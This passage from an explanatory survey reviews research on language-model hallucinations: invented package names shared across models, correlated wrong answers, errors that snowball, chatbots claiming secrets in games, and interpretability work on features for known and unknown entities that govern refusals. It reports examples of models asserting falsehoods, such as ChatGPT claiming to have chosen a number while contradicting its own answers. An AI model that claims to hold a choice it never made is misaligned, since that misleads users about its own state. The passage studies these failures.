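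Krishna and colleagues compared two models based on Llama 3.1 70B. Meta's version invented at least one package in 24.4% of its JavaScript responses, while Nemotron, which NVIDIA had trained further, did so in 0.2%. Nemotron may simply have used fewer packages, which would give each response fewer chances to include an invented one. Either way, the rate depended heavily on training after the models' shared pretraining.

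### Names that several models invent

A name that one model repeats could be a quirk of that model's weights. In the 2024 study, 81% of the distinct invented names came from only one of the 16 models. Even models from the same family, which presumably had similar training data, tended to invent different names.

Few of the names were misspellings of real package names. Among 76,489 invented Python names, 13.4% were within one or two characters of a real package, and nearly half were at least six characters away. Only 0.17% had belonged to packages later deleted from the registry, while 8.7% belonged to real JavaScript packages that the models had recommended for Python.

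*The Range Shrinks, the Threat Remains* (Churilov, 2026) repeated the study with the same prompts on five newer models: Claude Sonnet 4.6, Claude Haiku 4.5, GPT-5.4-mini, Gemini 2.5 Pro and DeepSeek V3.2. The models produced 199,840 responses in April 2026. In November, Churilov checked the package names in them against the live registries, using two methods in each of two rounds, and excluded built-in modules and the import names of real packages. A name counted as invented if no such package existed when the model wrote it.

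Between 3.6% and 5.0% of the packages each model named were invented. These rates are close to those of OpenAI's models in 2024 and far below the 21.7% average for open models at that time. DeepSeek V3.2, the only open model in the new group, had a rate of 4.8%.

All five models invented the same 104 names, whereas the 2024 study found that most names came from a single model. The findings differ partly because the 2024 study included many weaker models, which invented far more names. The rest of the difference comes from counting distinct names, which gives a name that appeared once the same weight as one that appeared fifty times.

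In Churilov's totals, the 104 names that all five models invented are less than 5% of the 2,282 distinct invented names, but they account for 2,699 of the 6,363 mentions, or 42%. These shared names came up about 26 times each on average, compared with 1.7 times for the others. A name needs at least five mentions to appear in all five models, so some difference is inevitable, but 26 is far above that minimum. The models seem to share a small set of false names that they use often, and to invent a much larger number of rare ones that differ between models.

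Churilov found invented package names that recurred across prompts and models. But each prompt was run only once per model, so the experiment can't show how often the newer models would repeat a name if asked the same question ten times.

Churilov suggests two reasons why different models would invent the same name. The first is shared training data. AI companies collect much of the same public text, and tutorials often refer to a package by its module name or an informal name. A model can learn such a name from many correct sentences and then wrongly present it as the name of a package to install.

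Second, models extend naming conventions too far. For example, the main package of the JavaScript framework Ember includes a module that programmers refer to in their code as "@ember/service". This looks like the name of a separate npm package, but there is nothing to install under that name. Four of the 104 shared names are of this type. Another 54 are one character away from the name of a registered package, although with millions of registered names, some near matches would occur by chance.

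Neither explanation accounts for why some models overlap more than others. To compare two models, Churilov divided the number of invented names they shared by the number that either of them produced. The average across pairs was 0.22. DeepSeek V3.2 and GPT-5.4-mini had the highest figure, 0.34, although they come from different companies. The two Claude models had one of the lowest, 0.18. The companies don't publish their training data, so outsiders can't check whether DeepSeek and OpenAI used more of the same text.

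### Guessing the answers to made-up questions

Shared package names could come from specific mistakes in the models' training text. In an earlier experiment, described in *Shared Imagination*, Zhou, Xiong and colleagues (2024) looked for agreement between models on subjects that no one had written about. They had 13 models from the GPT, Claude, Mistral and Llama families make up concepts and write multiple-choice questions about them. One question was which celestial event would herald the return of the Enlightened Sage Paulasha in the Zorban faith. Each question had four options, and the model that wrote it chose which one was correct.

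All 13 models then answered the questions in new conversations, with the options shuffled. They used greedy decoding, so sampling could not affect their choices. Excluding refusals, they picked the "correct" option 54% of the time, against 25% by chance. They did best on questions that they or models in the same family had generated.

In a second version, the question writer first made up a paragraph about its concept and then based a question on that paragraph. The answering models chose the intended option 86% of the time without ever seeing it.

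Zhou and colleagues tested several ways a question might give away its answer. Three of the researchers tried to answer 340 of the questions themselves. They found some clues, such as a made-up word from the question that appeared in only one option, but scored far below every model.

Another possibility was that the models picked the longest option. For most question writers, the correct option was the longest in more than half of the questions based on a paragraph. In questions not based on a paragraph, length gave almost no help.

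The researchers also tested perplexity, a measure of how improbable a model finds a text. They gave four open models each question without its options and measured the perplexity of each possible answer. Picking the answer with the lowest perplexity gave results similar to human guessing.

| Way of choosing | Questions written directly | Questions based on a paragraph |
|---|---|---|
| At random | 25% | 25% |
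| Longest option | slightly above 25% | over 50% for most writers |
| Lowest perplexity | 32% to 34% | about half |
| The 13 models | 54% | 86% |

None of these methods comes close to the models' scores. But the researchers tested the clues one at a time, and a model could combine many weak ones. For example, a model that writes a question with the correct option already set may phrase the other three slightly differently, in ways that similar models detect but people don't. It remains unknown what the clues are and how much of the score they explain together.

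Other results suggest that the more a model writes, the more predictable its text becomes to other models. When models wrote five questions in a row, the later ones were easier to answer than the earlier ones, and longer questions were easier than shorter ones. This could be why the hidden paragraph helped so much, though longer questions may also be easier because they contain more clues. Hidden text helped much less in fiction. On questions about imaginary stories, the models scored 54% when the writer had only imagined the story and 58% when it had written the story out first.

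The ability seems to come from pretraining. Mistral 7B and Llama 3 8B did as well before they were trained to follow instructions as after. Models from before ChatGPT, including one with 20 billion parameters, scored at or just above chance, so size alone doesn't produce the ability. Zhou and colleagues suspect that newer models share the ability because their training texts are similar. The older models may also have been bad at multiple-choice questions of any kind.

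As with packages, models asked directly about a made-up paragraph often said that the concept in it wasn't real. They were much less likely to say so when answering a question based on that paragraph, even when the options included that the concept didn't exist.

The experiment shows that models from different makers can favour the same fiction when they choose greedily among options that a model has already written. It doesn't test whether two models would independently invent the same Zorban faith.

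Later studies have found similar agreement on ordinary test questions. *LLMs and the Madness of Crowds* (Bradley, 2024) found that models' wrong answers were systematically correlated. The largest comparison, *Correlated Errors in Large Language Models* (Kim, Garg and colleagues, 2025), used two public collections of test results. When two models both got a question wrong, they chose the same wrong option 60% of the time in one collection (71 models), against 33% by chance, and 42% of the time in the other (349 models), against 13% by chance. More accurate models agreed more on their errors, even when they came from different companies. Some of this agreement may come from mistakes in the answer keys, since good models would be marked wrong for giving the same right answer.

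Shared errors limit what a user can gain by asking several models and taking the most common answer. In *Do Large Language Models Know Colombian Law?* (2026), the models that got a question wrong picked the same wrong option 87% of the time on average. A majority vote among 15 models got 84.3% of the questions right, while the best single model got 90.5%. At least one of the 15 models gave the correct answer on 98.4% of the questions.

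## One prompt that yields both true and false answers

When asked for Adam Kalai's birthday, a model gave a different wrong date on each attempt, while some invented package names appeared on every run. Other prompts produce a true answer on some attempts and a false one on others. These prompts help separate the effect of sampling from the effect of the prompt, because two runs of the same prompt differ only in which tokens are sampled.

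In *Hallucination as Trajectory Commitment*, Akarlar (2026) looked for prompts that yield both true and false answers from Qwen2.5-1.5B, a small open model that continues text and was not trained as a chatbot. Most of the 61 prompts were unfinished sentences, such as "The capital of Myanmar is a city called". The model completed each one 20 times at a temperature of 0.7. A program searched each completion for expected words and labelled it true, false or unclassified. A prompt counted as mixed if at least two of its completions were labelled true and at least two false.

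| Subject of the prompt | Prompts | Mixed | True | False | Unclassified |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Fictitious entities | 22 | 8 | 9% | 89% | 2% |
| False premises | 14 | 12 | 34% | 50% | 17% |
| Single facts | 14 | 4 | 16% | 23% | 61% |
| Arithmetic | 4 | 2 | 55% | 9% | 36% |
| Several facts combined | 4 | 0 | 91% | 0% | 9% |
| Common misconceptions | 3 | 1 | 82% | 12% | 7% |
| All | 61 | 27 | 28% | 50% | 22% |

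The table's totals are sums of Akarlar's counts for each prompt, and they differ slightly from the paper's summary. The summary lists 13 mixed false-premise prompts, but one produced only a single false completion, and the total of 27 is correct only if that prompt is left out. The summary also lists nine prompts about fictitious entities that always led to a hallucination. Eight did so in all 20 runs, and the ninth did so in 19, with its other completion unclassified.

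False completions outnumbered true ones on 18 of the 27 mixed prompts, so most of these prompts are not clear cases of sampling noise. True completions were more common on seven, and two were tied. For the capital of Kazakhstan, the model was right 13 times and wrong four times, so sampling introduced the errors. For Myanmar, it was right three times (Naypyidaw) and wrong 17 times, with answers such as Yangon, the former capital. In that case, sampling occasionally produced the correct answer, and a lower temperature would probably have made the model wrong more often.

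Kim and colleagues would call the errors on mixed prompts semantic illusions, because the model answers correctly in other samples. Errors on prompts that never produced a true completion may be what they call confabulations, which they attribute to missing or inaccessible memory. That explanation fits the prompt about a nonexistent treaty, since there are no facts about it to recall.

The labels are crude. Most completions about US presidents and chemical elements contained none of the expected words, so the row for single facts is weak evidence of what the model knows. One completion labeled false continued the prompt "Since the Amazon River flows through Europe," with a remark that the river affects the local climate, which accepts the premise but adds no new falsehood.

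### Why the runs separate after the first token

Before the first token is drawn, all 20 runs of a prompt have the same activations and logits, so the model's internal state can't be used to predict how a particular run will go. After the draw, one run continues from the start of "Naypyidaw" and another from the start of "Yangon". Akarlar measured the gap between true and false runs with the KL divergence, which is zero when two sets of probabilities are identical and grows as they differ more. It was zero before the first token and passed 0.5 immediately after it in 23 of the 25 prompts analysed. In the other two, both arithmetic problems, it passed 0.5 one token later.

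Akarlar concludes that the model commits to truth or falsehood at the first token. This is right for Myanmar, because the first token is the beginning of the answer. But any two runs with different first tokens will have different probabilities for the second token, whether or not the difference affects the truth. Two groups of runs picked at random would often separate in the same way. In the paper's Amazon example, a true and a false completion both begin with "it", and the true one continues for several more words before rejecting the premise.

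### Copying activations between true and false runs

To test whether the activations cause the outcome, Akarlar used activation patching. In each trial, Akarlar took a true run and a false run of the same prompt, copied one layer's activations from one run into the other just after the first token, and let the model continue. Eight mixed prompts with three trials each gave 24 trials in each direction for each of the model's 28 layers.

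Inserting activations from a false run into a true run made the answer false in up to 87.5% of trials, at layer 20. Inserting activations from a true run into a false run corrected the answer in at most 33.3%, at layer 24. Akarlar interprets hallucinations as attractors, which are states that a system tends to enter and stay in. On this view, a hallucination is like a deep valley that the model can enter with a small push but leave only with sustained effort.

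A simpler explanation is that the model usually got these prompts wrong anyway. When Akarlar reran them without any patch, only 10.4% of 48 completions were true. A patch that merely disrupted a run, after which the model produced an ordinary completion, would therefore turn most true runs false and few false runs true. Patching true runs with activations from other true runs and counting how many turn false could rule this out. Akarlar reports the equivalent test for false runs, 12.5% of which turned true, but not for true runs.

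The results for individual layers offer another check. Averaged over all 28 layers, the trials ended as follows.

| Trial | Ended true | Ended false | Unclassified |
|---|---|---|---|
| True run, activations from a false run | 15% | 68% | 17% |
| False run, activations from a true run | 16% | 67% | 17% |

In both rows, about one run in six ended true, regardless of how it had started and which activations it received. Each trial probably amounted to a fresh attempt at the prompt, in which case the asymmetry is only the ratio of false to true completions that these eight prompts produce anyway. It is possible, but less likely, that the effects of the original run and the patch cancelled out exactly.

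The peak figures are weak evidence for the attractor theory, because they are the best of 28 layers with only 24 trials each. If every layer had the average rate, at least one would still reach 33.3% repaired slightly more than half the time, and the same is true of 87.5% spoiled. Results also varied when the same single patch was repeated at layer 20, where it repaired 12.5%, 20.8%, 29.2% and 33.3% of false runs in different parts of the paper. Akarlar reports that patching four tokens in a row raised the repair rate from 12.5% to 33.3%, as expected for a deep valley, but repetitions of the single patch varied by that much on their own.

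The comparison with controls uses the highest of those four figures. That figure differs from the 10.4% baseline with a p-value of 0.025. Compared with patches taken from a different prompt, which repaired 12.5%, the p-value is 0.056, slightly above the usual 0.05 threshold for significance. Akarlar calls the best-layer results exploratory and recommends at least 100 trials per condition. Larger models and models trained as chatbots may behave differently.

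### Predicting the error rate before the first token

The activations before the first token is sampled may predict how often a prompt leads to false completions, although they can't predict how a single run will end. Akarlar trained probes on these activations to predict each prompt's hallucination rate, leaving that prompt out of the training data. At the best layer, the predicted and actual rates correlated at 0.776. None of 1,000 random reshufflings of the rates produced a correlation close to that.

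The probe seems mainly to have detected the type of prompt. The correlation was −0.05 among prompts about fictitious entities and −0.20 among false-premise prompts, so the probe couldn't distinguish risky prompts from safer ones within either category. It did somewhat better on single facts, at 0.45, but with only 14 prompts this could be chance. Predicting each prompt's rate from the average of the other prompts in its category is much simpler and works better overall, with a correlation of 0.84.

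Still, the prompt had a large effect before sampling began. At the same temperature, the model produced falsehoods in 89% of completions about fictitious entities and in none of the completions that combined several facts.

### Errors that lead to more errors

An early falsehood can cause later ones even if the model has the knowledge to avoid them. In *How Language Model Hallucinations Can Snowball*, Zhang, Press and colleagues (2023) put 1,500 yes-or-no questions to the versions of ChatGPT and GPT-4 available at the time. The questions were of three kinds: whether a number was prime, whether a US senator from a given state had attended a given college, and whether a list of flights connected two cities. Both models opened with "Yes" or "No" more than 95% of the time and then explained their answer. ChatGPT was wrong on 60% of the questions and GPT-4 on 83%. These rates aren't a fair measure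 of general accuracy, because all the questions of one kind had the same right answer, and a model that habitually gave the opposite answer could get nearly all of them wrong.

GPT-4 stated that 9,677 was not prime because it equalled 13 × 745, but when asked separately, it denied that 13 was a factor. In new conversations, ChatGPT rejected 67% of the false claims it had used to support wrong answers, and GPT-4 rejected 87%. For the prime numbers, "No" was the right reply to every check, so a model that tended to say no could have seemed to recognize its errors. That tendency can't explain the flight results, because GPT-4 wrongly answered "Yes" to 88% of the flight questions and then, in 94% of those cases, rejected a connection it had invented.

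The researchers used greedy decoding, so sampling noise did not cause these errors. At temperature 0.9, GPT-4's error rate was almost the same, at 82%. Zhang and colleagues point out that a transformer does a limited amount of computation for each token, too little to test a large number for primality or trace a route through many flights. The opening "Yes" or "No" is therefore partly a guess. That answer then becomes part of the input, and the model was trained on text in which explanations usually agree with the answers before them. When the researchers added "Let's think step by step", the error rates fell to 9% for ChatGPT and 4% for GPT-4. But 55 of GPT-4's 58 remaining errors included claims that it rejected when asked separately.

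Later work found the same pattern in longer texts. Chakrabarti compared claims that followed a supported claim with claims that followed an unsupported one, in answers from four Qwen3 models. The smallest model's claims were unsupported 74% of the time after a supported claim and about 80% of the time after an unsupported one. For the largest model, the share rose from 29% to about 50%. The effect persisted under greedy decoding, so a run of errors can start without random sampling. Difficult details may also cluster together, which would produce the same pattern without one error causing the next. Chakrabarti found better evidence of a cause by using a stronger model to help adjust the probabilities only between an unsupported claim and the next claim, which prevented 21% to 60% of the second errors.

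In medical conversations, *MedBench v5* (2026) found that missing or delayed information mainly made models more likely to keep unsupported claims and reuse them in a diagnosis. It had little effect on how often models introduced such claims. Writing out intermediate reasoning doesn't always help. *Auditing Meta-Cognitive Hallucinations in Reasoning Large Language Models* (2025) describes a case in which a model reached a correct claim while checking its work, then added unreasonable assumptions and ended with a hallucination.

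*Self-Correction Bench* (Tsui, 2025) put the same mistake, such as 1 + 1 = 3, either in the user's message or in the part of the reply that the model had supposedly already written. Fourteen open models then continued the reply at temperature zero. On average, they were 64.5% less likely to reach the right answer when the mistake was in their own reply. Adding the single word "Wait" after the mistake removed 89.3% of this difference, so the models could often correct the mistake but didn't. Tsui attributes this to ordinary chat training data, which contains almost no self-corrections. Further training on 5,306 examples of corrected errors reduced the difference by 76%.

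However, Tsui had inserted those mistakes. Models corrected only 4.3% to 10.8% of the errors they had made themselves when these appeared in a user's message. Zhang and colleagues found much higher rates, 67% and 87%, probably in part because they asked about one narrow claim at a time, which showed the model where to look. Models seldom find a false claim in a longer text, even though they can often reject it when someone singles it out.

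### The object that nobody chose

*Role-Play with Large Language Models* (Shanahan, McDonell and Reynolds, 2023) applies a similar argument to a statement about the model itself, rather than about the outside world as in the earlier examples. In the game of twenty questions, one player thinks of an object and the other tries to identify it with yes-or-no questions. Suppose a user asks a chatbot to think of an object without naming it, and the chatbot agrees and answers the user's questions. When the user gives up, the chatbot names an object that fits all its answers.

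The user then regenerates that last reply. The chatbot may name a different object that also fits the earlier answers. If it had chosen an object at the start, it would name the same one each time. Shanahan and colleagues conclude that it never chose one. At each stage, many objects remained possible, and each answer ruled some of them out.

This follows because an ordinary chatbot carries only the text of the conversation from one turn to the next, as *Remembering a Number Without Revealing It* (Kocakir and Ugurdag, 2026) explains. Servers do store some activations to save time, but the text and the weights completely determine them, so a choice the model hasn't written down leaves no record. The exception is a chatbot with somewhere private to write, such as hidden reasoning that the system keeps between turns.

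Baldelli, Zouaq and colleagues (2026) tested the argument in *LLMs Can't Play Hangman*. Four open models each played 50 games of hangman in which the model was supposed to choose a secret word. After four turns, the researchers made several copies of each game. In one copy, they asked the model for the secret word. In each of the others, they asked whether the secret was a particular word, either the one revealed in the first copy or another that fitted the game so far. The models confirmed the revealed word and rejected all the others in only 2% to 12% of games. When the system kept the models' hidden reasoning from turn to turn, the figure rose to between 82% and 98%.

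Baldelli and colleagues also offer a proof that no model limited to the visible conversation can keep a fixed secret, but it assumes that any word compatible with the conversation could be the secret. A model whose weights always produced the same word after the same opening could play consistently without storing anything, because it could regenerate the word on each turn. The low scores show that these models didn't do this reliably.

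ChatGPT's voice mode did worse than the twenty-questions argument predicts. In November 2026, Kocakir and Ugurdag played five games in which it had to choose a five-digit number and score their guesses. Each time, it said it had chosen one, but it contradicted its earlier answers. In one game, its first six answers left 73685 as the only possible number. When the researchers guessed 73685, it replied that only two digits were in the right place. It later gave its number as 34785, which contradicted five of its seven answers.

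Perfectly consistent answers wouldn't have proved that a secret number existed either. In a simulation, Kocakir and Ugurdag compared an honest host with one that had no secret number and answered each guess by picking at random among the numbers still possible. Players needed an average of 5.92 guesses against each host.

### Whether one answer shows a belief

Shanahan and colleagues argue that a language model doesn't literally have beliefs, but they distinguish two kinds of falsehood that resemble human ones. A model may make something up, or it may repeat wrong information encoded in its weights, which is closer to an honest mistake. They propose telling the two apart by generating the answer many times and measuring how much its meaning varies, which is what semantic entropy does.

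We can't make this distinction from a single answer. Of Qwen's 20 completions of the Amazon sentence, ten were true and ten were false. Someone who saw only one of them might conclude that the model believed the river was in Europe, or that it didn't, and neither conclusion would be justified. Together, the completions suggest only that the model accepts the premise about half the time with this wording and temperature.

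A long, detailed answer is only slightly better evidence than a short one, because the later sentences depend on the earlier ones. GPT-4 produced a factorisation of 9,677 because it had already written "No" when asked whether the number was prime, so the factorisation wasn't independent support for that answer. Asking about the factors in a new conversation removes that influence.

Consistent answers across repeated samples don't establish that a model believes them either. GPT-4 made about as many errors at a temperature of 0.9 as under greedy decoding, yet it rejected most of its own supporting claims when the question changed.

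## Familiar names that suppress the answer "I don't know"

Asking a model the same question repeatedly can show how often it makes a false statement, but not why it answers when it should decline. In *On the Biology of a Large Language Model*, Lindsey, Gurnee and colleagues (2025) looked for the reason in the internal workings of Claude 3.5 Haiku, a small commercial model that Anthropic released in October 2024.

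One example from Lindsey and colleagues was an invented person, Michael Batkin. When given "Michael Batkin plays the sport of" without the usual chat formatting, Claude completed the sentence with "pickleball". Pretraining encourages this, since the name of a sport nearly always follows such words. But when a user asked in a chat which sport Batkin plays, Claude apologised and said it could find no definitive record of him. The researchers looked for the features that caused this difference.

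### How to build an attribution graph

The researchers' main tool was the attribution graph, a diagram of the steps a model takes to produce one token. They trained a substitute for the model's MLPs with 30 million features that are easier to interpret than the original units. Only a small share of these features are active on any given text.

They ran each prompt through the substitute and added correction terms wherever its output differed from the real model's. They then calculated how much each active feature raised or lowered later features and the logit of the chosen token. Finally, they removed weak connections and manually grouped features with similar meanings.

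The graph describes the substitute, so it is only a hypothesis about Claude. The researchers tested this hypothesis by steering groups of features in Claude itself.

The researchers got satisfying insight from the graphs for about a quarter of the prompts they tried, and their published examples come from these successes. According to Anthropic's *Tracing the thoughts of a large language model* (2025), a summary for general readers, it takes a person a few hours to understand the circuits even for a prompt of a few dozen words. The method can therefore give good evidence that a mechanism exists but can't show what share of hallucinations the mechanism causes.

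### Michael Batkin and Michael Jordan

In the graph for the chat about Batkin, features related to sports pushed Claude towards naming a sport. Another group of features pushed it more strongly towards "I apologize". Lindsey and colleagues call these "can't answer" features, because they are active when the assistant questions a user's premise or says it lacks information.

Features that are active in almost any conversation between a user and the assistant directly activated the "can't answer" features, so declining seems to be Claude's default. Features for unfamiliar names, which also seem to be on by default whenever a name appears, activated the "can't answer" features further.

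When the user asked about the basketball player Michael Jordan instead, features specific to Jordan activated features for known entities and known answers. These suppressed the "can't answer" features, and Claude answered "Basketball".

When the researchers then activated the "known answer" features in the Batkin prompt, Claude named a sport, in some cases chess. When they suppressed those features in the Jordan prompt, which asked for a one-word answer, Claude sometimes replied with a word such as "Hypothetical" or "Underspecified". The questions hadn't changed, so the features must have affected whether Claude answered.

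Activating the "unknown name" features didn't make Claude decline the question about Jordan. The interventions that did work needed strengths well above the features' normal activity on these prompts, so Lindsey and colleagues suspect they found only part of the mechanism.

### A paper that Andrej Karpathy did not write

The same features help explain an error Claude made without any intervention. When asked to name one paper by the AI researcher Andrej Karpathy, it gave "ImageNet Classification with Deep Convolutional Neural Networks", a well-known paper he didn't write. It answered the same question about Josh Batson, one of the researchers behind the study, by saying it could not confidently name one.

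In the Batson prompt, the "can't answer" features were active and the "known answer" features were not. Activating the "known answer" features made Claude invent a paper, and the effect grew as they were activated more strongly. In the Karpathy prompt, several of the "known answer" and "known entity" features were already active, though more weakly than for Jordan. When the researchers suppressed them substantially, Claude eventually declined to answer.

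Claude seems to have recognised Karpathy's name, which switched off the default refusal even though it couldn't recall a paper. Familiarity with a name and knowledge of the requested fact can come apart in two ways:

| | Claude can recall the fact | Claude can't recall the fact |
|---|---|---|
| Familiar name | Correct answer (Jordan's sport) | Invented answer (Karpathy's paper) |
| Unfamiliar name | Unnecessary refusal | Justified refusal (Batkin's sport) |

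This is why a model can hallucinate about people whose names it recognises but about whom it has learned few facts. It refuses when a name is completely unknown, and usually answers correctly when the person is very famous.

*Graded Entity-Familiarity Readouts in Language Models* (Brzezinka, 2026) tested a larger set of names by asking Google's Gemma-4-12B about Polish athletes, writers, musicians and cities. The model declined many of the questions, but of the 149 subjects it did answer about, it was mostly right on only 13. The share of its answers that were correct rose from zero for the least-viewed tenth of subjects on Polish Wikipedia to only 25% for the most-viewed tenth.

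### Features for known and unknown entities in open models

*Do I Know This Entity?* (Ferrando, Obeso and colleagues, 2024) found similar features in open models a few months before Anthropic's study. It used sparse autoencoders, networks that express a model's activations at one layer as a combination of a few features from a large dictionary.

The researchers asked two Gemma 2 models, with 2 and 9 billion parameters, about basketball players, films, cities and songs. They counted an entity as known if the model got at least two facts about it right, and as unknown if it got them all wrong. For each feature, they subtracted the share of unknown entities that activated it from the share of known entities that did. They then chose the features that best separated the two groups across all four categories.

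The most general features were in the middle layers. One feature was active on unknown entities, including altered versions of famous names such as "Michael Joordan" and "20 Angry Men". The researchers found similar features in Llama 3.1 8B.

They then steered the chat version of Gemma 2 2B while it answered 100 questions about unknown entities. Adding the "unknown" feature raised refusals to almost 100%, and removing its direction from the model's weights greatly reduced them. Adding the feature also made the model decline a question about a famous player. Adding the "known" feature reduced refusals only slightly, although in one example it made the model invent details about a nonexistent player, Wilson Brown. The effects were weaker in the larger Gemma and in Llama.

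Ferrando and colleagues had found these features with autoencoders trained on the base model, before it learned to refuse. They suggest that the model learns to distinguish known from unknown entities in pretraining, and that post-training then uses this distinction for refusals. That fits the Batkin example, in which Claude declined only when the prompt was formatted as a chat.

They also found that the attention heads that carry facts from an entity's name to the answer attended more to known entities. Adding the "unknown" feature reduced this attention even when the entity was known. Attribution graphs would not show this effect because they hold the model's attention patterns fixed.

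Ardoin, Cai and Wunder, in *Where Confabulation Lives*, also found directions linked to invented facts about unknown entities, and could change a model's behaviour by steering along them.

### Whether models normally use these features

Ferrando and colleagues' intervention could be misleading because they added a vector about twice as long as the residual stream vector. Adding such a large vector could trigger a refusal by a route the model doesn't ordinarily use.

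Che and Li (2026), in *Does the Model Use the Feature?*, tested this on Gemma 2 2B. They reproduced the strong effect: steering raised abstentions on 400 questions about unknown entities from 33% to 79%. They then changed the "unknown" feature only at the last token of the entity's name. Raising it to a high value it reaches on ordinary prompts increased abstentions by 1.5 percentage points, within the margin of error. Raising it far beyond its natural range increased them by 12 points.

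In another test, Che and Li paired questions about known and unknown entities. Gemma abstained 28 points more often on the unknown ones. To see how much of this gap they could reproduce, they copied a feature's value from each unknown entity into its known partner. They then copied values from known to unknown entities to see how much of the gap they could remove. They did the same with a broader direction, the difference between the average activations for known and unknown entities, and also tested a direction of this kind in Llama 3.1 8B.

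| What Che and Li copied | Share of the gap reproduced | Share of the gap removed |
|---|---|---|
| "Unknown" feature, Gemma | 12% | 7% |
| "Known" feature, Gemma | 5% | 20% |
| Broader direction, Gemma | 27% | 61% |
| Broader direction, Llama | 89% | 7% |

None of the four effects of the single features was clearly different from zero. The broader directions had larger effects. The difference between known and unknown entities therefore seems to influence abstention, but mostly through activity that the two published features don't capture. In Llama, adding the direction nearly reproduced the behaviour, but removing it made little difference. Other components may carry the same information and compensate when the direction is removed.

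Che and Li's results aren't a direct test of Claude, whose features were found with a different method and whose circuit involved groups of features. But Lindsey and colleagues also needed unusually strong interventions, so the same doubt applies. The evidence for the circuit is the interventions together with the features' natural activity, which differed between Jordan, Batkin, Batson and Karpathy as the explanation predicts.

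Other attempts to control refusals have had mixed results. In *Perfect Detection, Failed Control*, Galeone, Ettorre and colleagues (2026) trained a probe on the chat version of Gemma 2 2B that perfectly separated questions about 50 real and 50 invented entities. Many of the invented names, such as "Norlandia", were obviously fake, which made the task easier. But steering along the difference between the two groups' average activations made the model refuse less and invent more. Galeone and colleagues used activations from the last token of the prompt rather than from the entity's name to compute this direction, which may partly explain why their result differs from Ferrando's.

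Combining a direction for detecting invented entities with one that promotes words typical of refusals worked better. The model then refused 73% of questions about obviously invented entities and 60% of those about more plausible inventions, while wrongly refusing about 2% of questions about real ones. This suggests that detecting an unfamiliar name and declining to answer are separate steps, which a model may connect only weakly.

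*Hallucination-Induction, Not Calibration* (Vicentino) examined a much larger model, Qwen3.6-27B, and found a feature that separated known from unknown entities with an AUROC of 0.814. Steering with that feature did not make the model better at refusing the right questions. Disabling 200 features raised wrong answers on questions about known entities from 62% to 77% and cut correct answers from 8% to zero.

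Brzezinka had the clearest success. In Gemma-4-12B, steering towards unfamiliarity raised refusals about well-known athletes from 24% to 100%. Steering towards familiarity reduced refusals about obscure and invented athletes from 73% to zero, and the model wrote fluent biographies of people who didn't exist. Steering by the same amount in random directions never caused a refusal and often made the text incoherent. However, Brzezinka steered at every token, so the result shows that familiarity can control refusals, but not that it normally does.

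The other large models in the same study, Bielik-11B, PLLuM-12B and Qwen3-14B, never refused in 1,600 answers each. Probes on the models' activations still distinguished real entities from invented ones, with AUROCs of 0.86 to 0.93. A model can therefore represent whether an entity is familiar without using that information to abstain. Claude's default refusal probably comes from its post-training, and we shouldn't expect every chatbot to have it.

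### What determines the invented answer

Switching off a refusal explains why Claude gives an answer, but not why it gives that particular one. Lindsey and colleagues describe the sport it named for Batkin as seemingly random. According to Anthropic's summary, Claude named chess "quite consistently" under the intervention. If so, sampling noise is a poor explanation, and something in the altered computation must have favoured chess. Neither account gives the number of attempts or traces how Claude arrived at the sport.

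The name Batkin may give a model very little information. *Contrastive Projection* (2026) compares a small model's activations when the same sentence names a real person or an invented one. For Marie Curie, the activations pointed to words such as "radioactivity". For an invented person, they pointed only to fragments of names. A model asked about Batkin would then have to rely on the rest of the prompt, which asks for a sport, and on general associations from training.

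Karpathy's name provides more information about which paper to guess. Lindsey and colleagues consider the ImageNet paper a reasonable guess because Karpathy is known for work on deep learning and the paper is famous in that field. His reputation makes a deep learning paper a likely guess, but many other deep learning papers would fit equally well, and the researchers didn't trace why Claude chose this one.

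Cheang, Chan and colleagues (2025), in *Do LLMs Really Know What They Don't Know?*, measured how often errors depend on associations with the subject. For example, a model that links Barack Obama with Chicago may correctly say that he studied there and wrongly say that he was born there. The researchers had Llama 3 8B complete 12,293 factual sentences with greedy decoding, then blocked attention to the subject's name and measured how much the answer probabilities changed. They classed an error as associated with the subject if the change was larger than the average for correct answers.

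By this measure, 16% of the model's 8,787 errors were associated with the subject. The cutoff is strict, since many correct answers would also fall below it, so the name may have had some influence on the remaining 84%. Associated errors made up 29% of all errors for popular subjects, compared with 1% for the least popular. The total error rate was lower for popular subjects, at 48%, than for the least popular, at 95%.

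Post-training may also be less effective against these errors. After Cheang and colleagues trained models to refuse, the models declined 82% of the questions that had produced unassociated errors, but only 33% of those that had produced associated ones. A wrong answer about a familiar subject can involve much the same internal process as a correct one, so it is harder to suppress without losing correct answers.

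### Knowledge or a guess from familiarity

Lindsey and colleagues doubt that Claude's circuit shows awareness of what Claude knows. The circuit clearly distinguishes familiar entities from unfamiliar ones, but they think Claude may just be making a plausible guess about what it is likely to know. The Karpathy error supports this view because several "known answer" features were active, whereas features that tracked whether Claude could recall one of Karpathy's papers should have stayed inactive.

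*Does Bielik Know What It Doesn't Know?* (2026), a study of the Polish model family Bielik, supports the same conclusion. In models with 1.5 to 11 billion parameters, a measure of activations separated famous from invented Polish names almost perfectly but was much less useful for predicting whether the model's answers would be correct.

Ferrando and colleagues are more willing to speak of self-knowledge, though they say it may be limited to recalling facts. When they asked Gemma 2 2B whether it was sure it knew an entity, it favoured "Yes" even for unknown entities, and steering with the "known" feature made "Yes" only slightly more likely. The information that affects refusals therefore has much less effect on the model's answers about its own knowledge.

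They also looked for features that distinguish correct from incorrect answers when a model doesn't refuse. The best one in an earlier Gemma model predicted errors with an AUROC of 0.732, using activations from before the answer began. In ordinary text, it was active on phrases about undisclosed or uncertain information, such as the unknown cause of a fire. The feature may reflect uncertainty about the particular answer, or it may only detect that the subject is obscure.

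## Components that favour answering over abstaining

Claude's default refusal depends on whether a name is familiar. But a question can contain only familiar names and still have no answer, for example if it asks about a future event. In *The Commit-Abstain Circuit*, Nguyen, Xu and colleagues (2026) argue that chat models answer such questions because of a failure of control rather than of knowledge. In their account, the model's activations already contain signs that the question is unanswerable, but these signs have too little effect on the reply.

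### The commit-abstain margin

Nguyen and colleagues measured each model's preference just before it produced the first token of its reply. They listed 17 tokens that typically begin an abstention, including "Unfortunately", "Unknown" and "Cannot", and treated every other token as the beginning of an answer. If $A$ is the set of abstention tokens, $C$ is the set of all other tokens and $z_t$ is the logit of token $t$, the commit-abstain margin for a prompt $x$ is

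$$\Delta(x) = \max_{t \in C} z_t(x) - \max_{t \in A} z_t(x)$$

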